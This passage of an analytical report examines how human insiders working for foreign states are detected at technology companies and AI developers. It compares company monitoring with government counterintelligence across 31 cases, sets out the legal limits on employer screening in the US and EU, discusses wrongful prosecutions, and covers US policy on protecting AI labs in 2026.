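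He also testified that officials had never warned him about possible ties to Chinese intelligence, according to *Nvidia CEO says he never reported affair that raised Chinese spying concerns* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026). President Trump reportedly received a briefing on the relationship in 2025 and chose not to act. Ratcliffe said he had briefed the eight senior members of Congress who receive the most sensitive intelligence, according to *Trump spy chief's truth bomb reveals 'de facto' scandal is too big* (Davis, 2026). If these accounts are right, officials told the president and leading lawmakers but did not warn the man whose phone and laptop were at risk.

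What the government told other people at Nvidia is still in dispute. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has demanded letters from the Commerce Department that would show what it told the company about Megaspeed. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a do-not-sell list in June 2025, so it evidently had some concern about the customer by then. A warning about smuggled chips would not necessarily have mentioned espionage, and the staff who handle export rules might not have known whom the chief executive was seeing.

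Singapore separately investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases. It found too little evidence of that offence but concluded that Huang had misrepresented her role at Megaspeed. She received a warning and left in February 2026, and the authorities barred her from returning. Gooding's *Where is Alice Huang?* mentions a report from unnamed sources that she was in Beijing in November. If so, a trial is unlikely, and the public may never see the intercepted messages or hear her response to them.

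### Why a government may stay silent

A government that learns about an insider has several reasons not to tell his employer. The warning may reveal the source, particularly if only a few people in the foreign intelligence service knew about the recruit. The government may want to follow him to his handler, or use him to pass on false information. It may also have diplomatic or commercial reasons to avoid a scandal. These can be good reasons for the state, but the company keeps losing data in the meantime.

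Officials can reduce the risk to a source by removing the report's origin before sharing it with the company, but the employer then gets a name without being able to judge how reliable the information is. GE handled such a lead well after the FBI told it about Xiaoqing Zheng's talk in Nanjing, because its investigators could look for encrypted files and build a case on their own evidence. With a vaguer warning or poorer logs, they might have had to either dismiss a possibly innocent engineer or keep a possible thief.

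A company also has to decide who should receive the warning. A warning to the chief executive may fail if he is the target, and a manager may himself be the insider, as Peter Williams was at Trenchant. A small group with independent authority to investigate senior staff would be safer, but officials have to know that it exists and trust it with the information.

Secret sources are probably faster than they appear from the public cases. Governments can discuss Bell and Farewell because the sources are dead, safe or already known to the other side, while a recent success may remain classified for decades. Governments also keep failures secret, including warnings that arrived too late or never left the agency. Still, a company cannot plan around successes it will never hear about. It cannot recruit an officer in a foreign ministry, ask an ally to read the ministry's messages, or find out whether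 its name is already in an intelligence file.

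## How do the channels compare, and what does the record miss?

The table groups 31 of the cases by who controlled the channel that produced the trigger. "Commercial" means a private company or its staff did the recruiting, and "alleged" marks accusations that no court has ruled on.

| Firm and person | Kind of insider | Trigger | Who controlled the channel | Detection lag | Lost by then | Legal outcome |
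|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, unnamed employee | None: he refused a criminal recruiter | Reported approach | Company | Four days or less | Nothing | Recruiter pleaded guilty |
| Phillips 66, Tan | Commercial | Review after resignation | Company | One day | Files on two drives, later recovered | 24 months |
| Apple, Zhang | Self-starting | Review after resignation | Company | Two days, or a month or more | About 40 GB of data, hardware | 120 days |
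| Apple, Wang | Unclear, alleged | Log review | Company | 21 months | Source code | In China, untried |
| TSMC, Chen Li-ming and others | Commercial | Unusual file access | Company | Nearly two years | At least 700 photographs | Two to ten years |
| KnowBe4, unnamed worker | State-placed | Software alert | Company | Less than a day | Nothing | Unknown |
| Amazon, unnamed worker | State-placed | Keystroke delay | Company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
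| AMSC, Karabasevic | Commercial | Engineers found the code in a turbine | Company | Under ten months | Turbine control software | Sinovel convicted and fined |
| Google, engineer in the Iran case | Unclear, alleged | File transfers | Company | Unknown | Hundreds of files | Charged |
| OpenAI, Alfozan | Unclear, alleged | Staff found a recorder | Company | Two days | Unknown | Awaiting trial |
| GE Power, Zheng | Self-starting | FBI lead about a talk | State | At least five months | Turbine files | 24 months |
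| Motorola, Jin | Self-starting | Airport search | State | Two days | Nothing known | Four years |
| Hughes, Bell | State-recruited | Polish source | State | About three years | Radar and missile documents | Eight years |
| Systems Control, Schuler | State-recruited, through Harper | Source with access to Polish intelligence | State | Unknown | Missile-defence documents | Died before any arrest; Harper got life |
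| MBB, Rotsch | State-placed, probably | Farewell's documents | State | Nearly 30 years | Aircraft designs | Convicted |
| Boeing, Chung | State-recruited, perhaps after volunteering | Letter in Mak's house | State | About 26 years | Unknown share of 300,000 pages | 15 years, eight months |
| Twitter, Alzabarah | State-recruited, alleged | Warning from Western officials | State | Six months | Records of 6,000 users | Fled, untried |
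| Akamai, Doxer | Self-starting | Foreign government passed on his offer | State | Under 15 months | Nothing | Six months |
| DuPont, Liew | Commercial; state role unproven | Anonymous tip | Neither | About 12 years | Pigment process | 15 years; case against the buyers dropped |
| Google, Ding | Self-starting | Outsider's tip | Neither | 19 months | More than 1,000 files | One day under a year; appealing |
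| Verizon and Infosys, Li | State-recruited | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; he began by 2012 | Unknown | 48 months |
| GE Aviation, unnamed engineer | State-recruited | Unknown | Unknown | Under five months | Five training files | No charges; handler got 20 years |
| Power Paragon, Mak | State-recruited | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Navy propulsion data | More than 24 years |
| Twitter, Abouammo | State-recruited | Unknown | Unknown | Under four years | Data on critics | 42 months |
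| United Technologies, Long | State-recruited, probably | Border search or an earlier lead | Unknown | Five to eight months | Documents, perhaps a hard drive | Pleaded guilty |
| Volvo Cars and Scania, consultant | State-recruited | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Three years |
| L-3, Liu | Unclear | Border inspection or an earlier lead | Unknown | Unknown | Laptop files taken to China | Five years, ten months |
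| Boeing, Justice | Self-starting | USB check or his letter to the embassy | Unknown | Unknown | At least one schematic | Five years |
| Trenchant, Williams | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | At least eight exploits or parts | 87 months |
| ASML and NXP, engineer | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Technical information | Three years, for breaking sanctions |
| Pittsburgh Corning, unnamed employee | None: he helped catch commercial buyers | Perhaps a report of trespassers | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing known | 18 months for the main buyer |

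Companies controlled the channel in ten cases and governments in eight. In two more, the first report came from an outsider, and in eleven the public evidence does not settle what the trigger was. These totals do not show how common each channel is, because most of the cases were chosen for having enough published detail to show how a channel works. A different selection could easily put governments ahead.

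Ten of the 31 people are confirmed, probable or alleged state-recruited insiders. Governments triggered detection in four of those cases, and the trigger is unknown or disputed in the other six. No company's own channel is known to have come first in any of the ten.

Company security's poor record in the table is partly a result of how cases are classified as state-recruited. The FBI could show that the GE Aviation engineer had a handler because it read the handler's messages. Apple's investigation of Xiaolang Zhang began with his resignation and ended with proof of a theft. Nothing suggests that Zhang had a handler, but if he had, Apple could not have searched the handler's email, and his entry in the table would probably be the same.

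The lags should also be compared with care. In five of the eight company cases with a known lag, the trigger came within days, although Zhang's may have taken longer. Of the seven government cases with a known lag, only Jin's took days, and two took more than 25 years. But Tan and Zhang drew attention by resigning, which a recruit who stays in his job does not do. Companies also discard the records that would reveal a very long theft. Spooner and colleagues advised employers to keep access logs for at least one month. An employer that kept only a month of logs could not tell from them that a theft had gone on for 26 years.

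A short lag does not guarantee a small loss, either. Zhang took about 40 gigabytes, possibly in a few days, while the GE Aviation engineer gave up five files in nearly five months.

### Three larger collections

Researchers have assembled much bigger sets of cases. The two CERT studies cover insiders who stole from American organisations for a foreign beneficiary. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) analyses a database kept by PERSEREC, the Pentagon's research centre on personnel security. CSIS, a Washington think tank, keeps a list of Chinese espionage against the United States.

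| Collection | Size | Who or what is in it | Information about detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spooner and colleagues | 10 cases out of more than 300 | Theft of intellectual property for a foreign beneficiary | No tally; six of ten case summaries give a route |
| Collins and colleagues | 29 cases out of more than 700 | The same, where the insider used computers | No tally; a few of the six case summaries give a route |
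| Herbig | 209 people, 1947 to 2015 | American citizens who spied or tried to | How long they spied, but no count of how they were found |
| CSIS | 224 incidents since 2000 | Chinese espionage, including hacking | Usually a date and a sentence or two |

None of these sources can confirm or refute the pattern in the 31 cases, because none counts the events that triggered detection. The CERT summaries come closest. Together they describe 13 different cases, and eight of the summaries describe how the theft was discovered. Five of the eight discoveries began inside the victim company, two came from chance encounters with outsiders, and one came from an airport search.

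In one of the five cases, a research associate made more than 15 trips to sell his employer's secrets to a foreign competitor. According to Collins and colleagues, the competitor's technology advanced too quickly and a coworker reported a suspected insider. In another, a chemist resigned abruptly from a paint company, which examined the chemist's laptop and found a hidden file containing 44 gigabytes of data. Neither summary shows that a state recruited the employee.

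Company channels do better in the CERT summaries than in the table, but the inclusion rules may explain the difference. Collins and colleagues left out thefts of classified or export-controlled information, the cases government counterintelligence is most likely to be watching. That rule would exclude Chi Mak and the GE Aviation engineer, whose five files were export-controlled.

By contrast, most of the 209 people in Herbig's data committed what she calls classic espionage, passing national security secrets to a foreign government. Among the 67 who began in 1990 or later, about 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited, 16 directly by foreign intelligence services and 11 by friends or relatives. Her database contains only American citizens, so it would omit a foreign engineer working in California on a visa.

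She reports, as good news for counterintelligence, that spying for many years became less common among American spies. Of those who started between 1947 and 1979, 37% spied for five years or more, compared with 26% of those who started in the 1980s and 18% of those who started later.

Some of that fall may be real, but some of it must come from the cut-off date. If two engineers both started spying in 2012, and the FBI caught one in 2013 and the other in 2022, a study ending in 2015 would include only the first and count him as a quick detection. People who began in 1960 had half a century to be caught. Herbig's database shows the effect. It grew from 173 people in 2008 to 209 in 2015, and some of the 36 additions had begun spying decades earlier.

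The CSIS list is the least useful for this purpose. Hacking accounts for 46% of its incidents, and those need not have involved an insider. Eight of the 31 cases in the table also appear on the list, but CSIS dates them too inconsistently to calculate detection lags. It puts Jin under March 2008, 13 months after customs officers stopped her, and Chung under February 2008, when prosecutors charged him. It puts AMSC's case under the month of the theft. CSIS also presents Pangang's part in the DuPont theft as a fact, although prosecutors have since dropped that case.

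CSIS acknowledges that its list is incomplete and "more anecdotal than we would like". It adds that a rise in incidents after 2009 could reflect more spying or just more reporting.

The unit of counting also differs. CSIS counts Chi Mak's case as one incident, but according to an FBI brochure, four members of his family also received sentences of up to ten years. A study that counted people could record the case five times.

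### Cases that never reach a list

All these collections depend on someone making a case public, and companies often have good reasons not to. A firm that finds an engineer copying files can dismiss him the same day, while a prosecution may take years, alarm investors and put the stolen designs before a court. The FBI agent Bradley Hull described companies dismissing an employee after the bureau warned them about him. The Security Executive Council (2018), a research and advisory firm, notes that a well-known estimate of American losses, "hundreds of billions" of dollars a year, left out companies that did not detect or report economic espionage.

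A list of convictions would omit suspects who left before they could be tried, as Alzabarah and Wang did. Glenn Souther, the Navy photographer who spied for the Soviet Union, is an older example. Camp and Williams describe how investigators interviewed him in 1986 without first gathering evidence. The interview alerted him, and he defected.

Herbig's rules are better in this respect. She included people who defected, died or killed themselves before trial, and people the authorities allowed to retire, if there was clear evidence of spying. Her team also looked for information on how each person was caught, but she warns that open sources are "often deliberately vague" about counterintelligence. She adds that some cases are undoubtedly still secret and others still undiscovered.

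These gaps distort the comparison in different directions. The record undercounts detections by companies, because they dismiss some insiders quietly, and by governments, because they keep some cases secret. It also leaves out insiders whom nobody ever found, which makes every channel look more effective than it is. Court cases cannot show which of these gaps is largest.

### What the East German files can show

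An archive that opens after a state collapses avoids some of these problems, because it records spies whether or not they were caught. The best example for technology comes from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service, part of the Ministry for State Security (Stasi), had a department for stealing Western science and technology. State-owned factories sent it wish lists. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked for samples and documents on the one-megabit memory chip, and agents delivered several items in 1988.

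*Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017) is based on the service's database of scientific and technical intelligence, which contains 189,725 items received from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Each entry has a date, a source and keywords, and the economists used the keywords to match the stolen information to industries.

Not all the informants were company insiders. The most productive, codenamed Froebel, supplied 5,344 items from the East German embassy in Washington. But many were engineers in mid-level jobs at Western firms. Glitz and Meyersson's 2016 draft quotes the historian Kristie Macrakis, who found that the department still had agents at IBM, Siemens, Texas Instruments and the computer maker DEC, among others, when the Berlin Wall fell in 1989. The aircraft maker MBB, where Manfred Rotsch spied for the KGB, also employed Dieter Feuerstein, who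 passed secret military plans to the Stasi.

The database does not show how many of these technology sources Western governments caught at the time. Glitz and Meyersson could see when an informant's deliveries stopped, but not why. The informant might have been arrested, changed jobs, retired or lost his nerve. Researchers could try to match the sources who stopped before 1989 with West German court records, but East Germany's foreign intelligence service destroyed almost all of its main archive in the first half of 1990.

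The trials that followed German reunification do not supply the missing figure either. Georg Herbstritt, a historian of the Stasi, puts the number of West Germans working secretly for the Stasi at about 3,000 in the late 1980s and 12,000 over four decades (*Inoffizielle Mitarbeiter von Stasi und Securitate in der Bundesrepublik*). In the 1990s German authorities investigated about 3,000 such people and charged about 500, most of whom had worked for the Stasi until the late 1980s.

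Prosecutors in the 1990s dealt mostly with people who had not been caught earlier, and the time limit for prosecution had passed in older cases. The 500 alone therefore cannot show whether West Germany missed nearly everyone. The totals also mix technology spies with political informants, smugglers and people who watched particular addresses. The files do show that East Germany ran many sources in the West, some of them inside leading technology firms, and that many were still working when the state fell.

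These were also firms of the 1970s and 1980s, which used paper drawings and kept few access logs. Modern software might have caught some of Feuerstein's generation, so the archive is weak evidence about what monitoring would miss today. It is better evidence about what secret sources can reveal. A major breakthrough in identifying Stasi agents came when the CIA obtained a copy of the Stasi's card index, which German investigators began to consult in 1993. A defector might have supplied that kind of record years earlier.

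The study also shows why the number of insiders caught is a poor measure of how well a country protects its technology. The average informant delivered 52 items, but the median was only four. In the final version of their article, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) estimated that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower by the end of the Cold War. Relatively few high-quality pieces of information accounted for most of that benefit. Catching a handful of the best informants could therefore have prevented far more damage than arresting hundreds of typical ones.

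### Can anyone estimate how many insiders remain hidden?

Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count the fish in a lake, can in principle estimate how many insiders nobody has found. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. With insiders, two detection channels take the place of the two catches. If one channel finds n₁ insiders, another finds n₂, and m people appear on both lists, the estimated total, including undetected insiders, is N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

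Suppose company monitoring finds 12 insiders in an industry and secret sources find 10, with four people on both lists. Monitoring found four of the ten people known from secret sources, or 40%. If it finds 40% of all insiders, then its 12 are 40% of the total, N, so N = 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. The two lists contain 18 different people, which leaves 12 undetected.

The calculation assumes that the channels work independently, but leads pass between them. If the FBI tells companies whom to examine, the overlap might rise from four to eight, which would lower the estimate to 15 even though the number of insiders had not changed. Quiet dismissals have the opposite effect. If companies fire people before any secret source can report on them, the overlap might drop to one, and the estimate would rise to 120.

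Even if the channels never communicate, the estimate can be too low because some insiders are easier to catch than others. In a hypothetical group of 100 insiders, 20 are careless and 80 are careful. Each of two channels catches half of the careless ones and 5% of the careful ones, so each finds 14 people on average (10 + 4). The expected overlap is about 5.2 people, almost all of them careless, so the formula gives 14 × 14 / 5.2 ≈ 38. That is 62 too low, mostly because it undercounts the careful insiders, whom a competent handler would have trained.

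Statisticians can correct for some of this with three or more lists, but they need to know who is on each list and how they got there, which the public cases don't show. None of the 31 people in the table is known to have been detected independently through two channels. Zheng came close, but GE found his encrypted files because the FBI had already given it his name. The formula divides by the overlap, which is zero here, so it gives no estimate.

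### Sherry Chen, Xi Xiaoxing and Anming Hu

Every channel can also lead investigators to the wrong person. The earlier calculation of false alarms showed how innocent suspects can outnumber guilty ones. Three American prosecutions that collapsed show how wrongful suspicion affects the people accused, although none of the three defendants worked for a technology company.

Sherry Chen was a hydrologist at the National Weather Service in Ohio. On a visit to China in 2012, she met a former classmate who had become a vice-minister for water, and he asked how the United States paid for repairs to its dams. Back home she looked for an answer, sent him links to public websites and asked an official at the Army Corps of Engineers for information. The official reported her. Investigators learned that she had used a colleague's password to enter a restricted database of dams, and that she had told them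 the wrong year for the meeting.

Agents arrested her in October 2014, but the case was weak because the password had circulated in her office and there was no evidence that she had given the classmate anything secret. Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, shortly before the trial. Her employer dismissed her anyway. An administrative judge later called her the victim of a "gross injustice", and she reached a settlement worth about $1.8 million in 2022.

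The official's report was reasonable, because companies ask staff to mention things like an employee passing on a foreign minister's question about infrastructure. Investigators later made the mistake of treating an explanation as a cover story when they could have checked it.

The evidence against Xi Xiaoxing, who chaired the physics department at Temple University in Philadelphia, was his email. Armed agents arrested him at home in May 2015, and prosecutors accused him of sending colleagues in China the design of a pocket heater, a device for making superconducting films that an American company had developed. His lawyers showed the emails to specialists, including one of the heater's inventors, who explained that the emails described a different device. Prosecutors dropped the case that September. How investigators obtained the emails is not public, though Xi has alleged in a lawsuit that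 they used foreign-intelligence surveillance.

Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, came to the FBI's attention in 2018, after an agent found what looked like a link to a Chinese talent programme online. Agents followed him for many months and found no spying. Prosecutors then charged him with fraud for allegedly hiding a part-time post at a Beijing university while working on research for NASA. At the trial in 2021, the agent admitted that he had wrongly told the University of Tennessee that Hu was connected to the Chinese military. The jury could not agree, and the judge later acquitted Hu because the evidence did not show that he had intended to defraud NASA.

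These suspicions began with a colleague's report, intercepted messages and an open-source search. Similar channels have exposed real insiders, so avoiding such mistakes by giving up one channel would be hard. A CERT case shows companies face the same difficulty. A laboratory employee noticed large amounts of material were missing, and suspicion fell on research fellows who had agreed to work with a foreign company. According to Spooner and colleagues, the charges failed because there was too little evidence that the information was proprietary.

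### The China Initiative

Hu's prosecution was part of the China Initiative, which the Justice Department launched in November 2018 to focus on Chinese economic espionage. The cases against Chen and Xi were older, but critics saw them as early signs of the same problem.

The critics argued that the department had started by looking for links to a country rather than evidence of a crime, and so had turned professors' paperwork errors into national security cases. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases in December 2021 and found that only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. An earlier study by the lawyer Andrew Kim found that, in economic espionage prosecutions from before the programme, about one in five defendants with Asian names was never proven guilty of spying or another serious crime, roughly twice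 the rate for defendants with Western names. Names are a crude guide to ancestry, and a dropped charge does not prove innocence, but the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

Defenders replied that the threat was real and that the programme included serious cases, such as those against Xu Yanjun and Zheng. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), published by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues for concern about companies in particular. It cites a report that 600 members of China's Thousand Talents Program worked for American firms, and names Xiaorong You, a chemist whom a jury convicted of stealing secrets about coatings for drink cans. But joining a talent programme is not a crime, so the figure of 600 shows how many people had a connection to China without showing how many stole anything.

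Nowrasteh's *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (2021), a study for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that espionage threatens national security and private property. It argues that the benefits of any countermeasure should still exceed its costs, and that the danger does not justify a measure as broad as a ban on immigration from China.

Statistics about who commits these thefts are less helpful to either side than they appear. In 22 of the 29 cases that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider was trying to benefit an organisation or government in his country of birth. CSIS writes that nationality predicts espionage but ethnicity does not, because Chinese citizens often have family in China whom the government can threaten. It says Americans of Chinese descent are "very unlikely to be recruited".

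Both findings come from people whom investigators caught. If agents spend most of their time examining Chinese engineers, most of the insiders they find will be Chinese, whatever the true proportions. Even if nationality does raise the odds that an engineer is an insider, those odds start very low, so nearly all Chinese engineers at American firms would still be innocent. Nationality is also hard to separate from ethnicity in practice. Chung, Mak and Jin, all on the CSIS list, were naturalised American citizens.

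The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who oversaw the department's national security cases, said he had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions, but that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors could still bring the same charges.

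## What does an AI developer lack without government counterintelligence?

Evidence that a foreign state has recruited an engineer is usually somewhere his employer has no right to look, such as his handler's email, a relative's bank account or his suitcase. A government can search all three, often without his knowledge. The table compares the American government's main powers with the closest thing a company can lawfully do.

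| What the government has | Nearest private substitute | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Secret sources in foreign services | Research firms that search public records for links to foreign states | They find only what someone has published |
| Intercepted communications | Monitoring of the company's own network and devices | Personal phones and accounts are out of reach |
| Border records and luggage searches | A travel-reporting rule, checked against log-ins | An employee can leave his work laptop at home |
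| Bank records | A credit report, with the employee's permission | It lists debts but not deposits |
| Surveillance warrants | A lawsuit, in which a court can order people to hand over documents | The company needs a suspect first, and he usually learns of the suit |
| Power to search and arrest | Searches of offices and company laptops, and dismissal | A company cannot search a home or stop someone boarding a plane |
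| Security clearances | A background check and interviews | The company cannot see intelligence files |

The difference between a developer's powers and the government's matters most early in an inquiry, when secrecy is valuable. The FBI can ask a secret court to approve surveillance of someone it has probable cause to believe is a foreign agent. It can also demand bank and credit records with a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval and usually forbids the bank to tell the customer.

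A company's strongest legal tool is a lawsuit. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge can, in extraordinary circumstances, order officers to seize stolen files before the defendant hears about the case. But the company has to persuade the judge that a particular person probably has its secrets. DuPont could sue Walter Liew in 2011 because an anonymous tip had named him.

Hewlett-Packard, the computer maker, got into serious trouble in 2006 for trying to go further. To find out who was leaking boardroom discussions to the press, investigators working for the company posed as directors and journalists to obtain their phone records. The chairwoman resigned, the company paid $14.5 million to settle with California, and Congress made it a federal crime to obtain phone records by deception, as it already was for bank records.

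### Background checks and lie detectors

American employers can learn a good deal about job applicants with their permission. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that buys a background report must first tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission, and it must show the applicant the report before rejecting them because of it. California allows credit checks only for certain jobs, including those with access to trade secrets, which probably covers most AI researchers.

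Once a company suspects an employee of misconduct, looser federal rules let an outside investigator look into him without his permission. If the company acts on the findings, it only has to give him a summary. The looser rules do not cover investigations of his creditworthiness, so the company still cannot secretly order a credit report.

Even if an engineer gave an employer permission to pull a credit report, the report would not show a $5,000 payment from a recruiter. Background checks are generally better at exposing false identities than at detecting recruitment, though KnowBe4's check missed the false identity of a North Korean it hired.

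Lie-detector tests are routine at the CIA and the FBI, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using them to screen staff. A company investigating a specific loss, such as one caused by industrial espionage, may ask an employee to take a test if he had access to what was lost and the company has reasonable grounds to suspect him. It must give him those grounds in writing at least 48 hours beforehand. It can't dismiss him for refusing or failing the test unless it has other evidence.

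Companies probably lose little from the polygraph ban. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees that included ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 loyal employees. If examiners relaxed the test until only about 40 loyal employees failed, eight of the ten spies would pass. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

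### Filtering by nationality

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by national origin, including ancestry, which limits how far an employer worried about Chinese espionage can keep Chinese engineers away from its model weights. Citizenship is legally separate, but immigration law bars most employers from turning away refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents because they are not citizens. Workers on temporary visas have less protection, although a rule aimed only at Chinese visa holders could still count as discrimination by national origin.

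Export controls, however, may require an employer to ask about a foreign employee's citizenship and apply for a licence, because showing her controlled technology in California can count as exporting it to her country. But employers can easily ask for too much. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the Justice Department accused it of using its export checks to demand unnecessary documents from permanent residents.

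Nationality would be a weak filter even if the law allowed it. In the earlier example, a company has two recruited insiders among 5,000 employees. Suppose 400 of the employees are citizens of the recruiting country, and each is 20 times (a deliberately high figure) as likely to be an insider as an employee who is not. The expected number of insiders among the 400 is 2 × (400 × 20) ÷ (400 × 20 + 4,600) ≈ 1.27, leaving 0.73 among everyone else.

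Excluding all 400 would remove more than 300 innocent employees for every insider and leave over a third of the insiders in place. That share would probably grow, because a foreign service that knew about the rule could recruit people of other nationalities. Ahmad Abouammo, who worked for Saudi Arabia inside Twitter, was an American citizen, and so was William Bell, who sold radar secrets to Poland.

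### Monitoring staff in America and Europe

American employers have much more freedom to watch what people do on company equipment. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally lets a company read messages on its own systems, especially if staff have accepted a monitoring policy. Some states add conditions. New York requires written notice, and California forbids recording a confidential conversation unless everyone in it consents. A company could break federal law by using a password saved on a work laptop to open an employee's personal email.

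An employer's search for spies may also turn up activity that the law protects. Labour law forbids employers to spy on staff who are organising over pay or conditions, and a 2025 California law protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. In the logs, an engineer sending documents to a regulator may look much like a spy sending them to a handler.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation requires employers to justify monitoring as necessary and proportionate to a legitimate purpose. An employee's consent is rarely valid, because someone who depends on the job cannot freely refuse. Companies can check criminal records only where EU or national law allows it. In Germany, the works council, which represents staff, must agree before a company installs software that can monitor employees. EU law also bans discrimination by ethnic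 origin and protects citizens of other member states from discrimination by nationality, but people from outside the EU have less protection against nationality discrimination.

GE's secret recording of Xiaoqing Zheng's screen would therefore have been harder to defend in Munich than in Schenectady, though perhaps not impossible. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind every EU member state, ruled for a Romanian engineer whose employer had read his private messages without warning him that it might do so. In 2019 it accepted hidden cameras in a Spanish supermarket because the manager had good reason to suspect serious theft. A specific lead, perhaps from a security service, would give a European company a much better case for covert monitoring than a general worry about espionage.

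### What Washington offers in late 2026

A developer that already has a suspect can report him to the FBI, which has long kept staff in its field offices to brief companies and receive their reports. The FBI arrested OpenAI's engineer nine days after staff found the recorder. Goswami (2026), in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, saw the speed and publicity of the arrest as a sign of how much is at stake for the government and the leading AI companies.

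Help is much less certain for a company that has no suspect, as was the case at Twitter until Western officials warned it about Ali Alzabarah. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave several national security agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect advanced AI. The partnerships may include intelligence about threats, help with "personnel vetting" and technical support like that given to defence contractors. The memorandum requires none of this help and gives companies no right to it.

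The officials responsible for these partnerships are the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency. The FBI, which leads counterintelligence inside the United States, is not among them but may still take part, since Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) lists it among the agencies that are to build close relationships with AI companies. The memorandum also covers threats that need no insider, such as distillation, in which a rival trains a model on another model's answers.

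On 4 October, the day after the 120 days ran out, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). Its leaders include Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose agencies have secret sources and intercepts that companies lack. The force could therefore be a good route for warnings, but The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have. In the Department of Justice's notice of the OpenAI arrest, Clayton said the case underlined why creating the force was so important. However, OpenAI had found the recorder four days before Trump announced the force, so the case is not evidence of what the force can do.

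In early December the force met executives from OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Meta, Anthropic and Nvidia to set safety deadlines under an accord with the White House, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Stronger internal controls could limit how many employees can copy model weights, but a company could not use them to identify which of those employees had a handler.

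### The shortage of spy hunters

The FBI may have fewer people to follow up a lead than it did two years ago. Five unnamed people told Lucas (2026) that counterintelligence squads in many of the bureau's 56 field offices had filled only 50% to 60% of their posts, and that several offices had halved the number of squads, according to Raw Story's summary, *Patel's FBI makes 'terrifying' cuts as agency shifts to Trump midterm vows* (2026). Lucas's investigation for the American broadcaster NPR, *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts*, attributed the cuts to the administration's focus on violent crime and immigration.

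Those percentages do not show how far staffing fell, because some posts may already have been empty. The bureau as a whole had lost more than 1,500 special agents since Trump returned to office but had only about 650 fewer in total, so it must have hired roughly 850. According to Raw Story, office heads were assigning new agents to violent crime or immigration instead of filling gaps in counterintelligence. Offices had also moved analysts to other work, which made it harder to open investigations and interpret evidence.

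Other accounts support this. Marcus, in *‘Patel needs to wake up’*, reports that former senior agents warned about the transfer of thousands of agents to immigration cases. A letter from Rep. Krishnamoorthi's office, citing press reports, says that counterintelligence specialists were rotating through immigration work. Rabinowitz, a CNN reporter, wrote that the FBI's director, Kash Patel, had fired a dozen agents and staff from a unit that monitored threats from Iran because they had worked on an investigation of Trump. These accounts may share some sources, so they corroborate one another less than they seem to.

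The FBI publicly maintains that this work is still important. In the notice of the OpenAI arrest, a week after NPR's report, Patel described protecting American AI as "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". The FBI's position and NPR's report could both be true, since a short-staffed bureau can still respond quickly when a famous company hands it a suspect and a recording device. It is more likely to neglect slow work, such as searching a handler's messages for the names of engineers at companies that have noticed nothing.

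The National Counterintelligence and Security Center, another source of early warnings, combines reports from across the government, including reports of Chinese attempts to recruit scientists and technical workers. It is therefore well placed to notice if one foreign service is approaching staff at several AI companies. But the center was already shrinking, and in September 2025 officials expected severe budget cuts there, according to Government Executive (2025).

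### Former intelligence officers at AI companies

Developers have responded partly by hiring people who used to do this work for the government. In *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, Constantin (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from American intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security, Aristedes Mahairas, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency. Anthropic has a national security advisory council whose members include David Cohen, twice deputy director of the CIA.

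The companies have changed their buildings too. OpenAI uses turnstiles and "tented spaces" to close off parts of its offices. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Researchers interviewed for *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also called for tighter limits on what employees can access, which a company can impose without help from the state.

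Former FBI agents know how intelligence services recruit insiders and whom to call at the bureau. But they need the same permission as any other private investigator to see an employee's credit report, and they may not share classified information they learned in their old jobs. Hiring one is therefore likely to help a developer more with acting quickly on a suspicion than with identifying a suspect.

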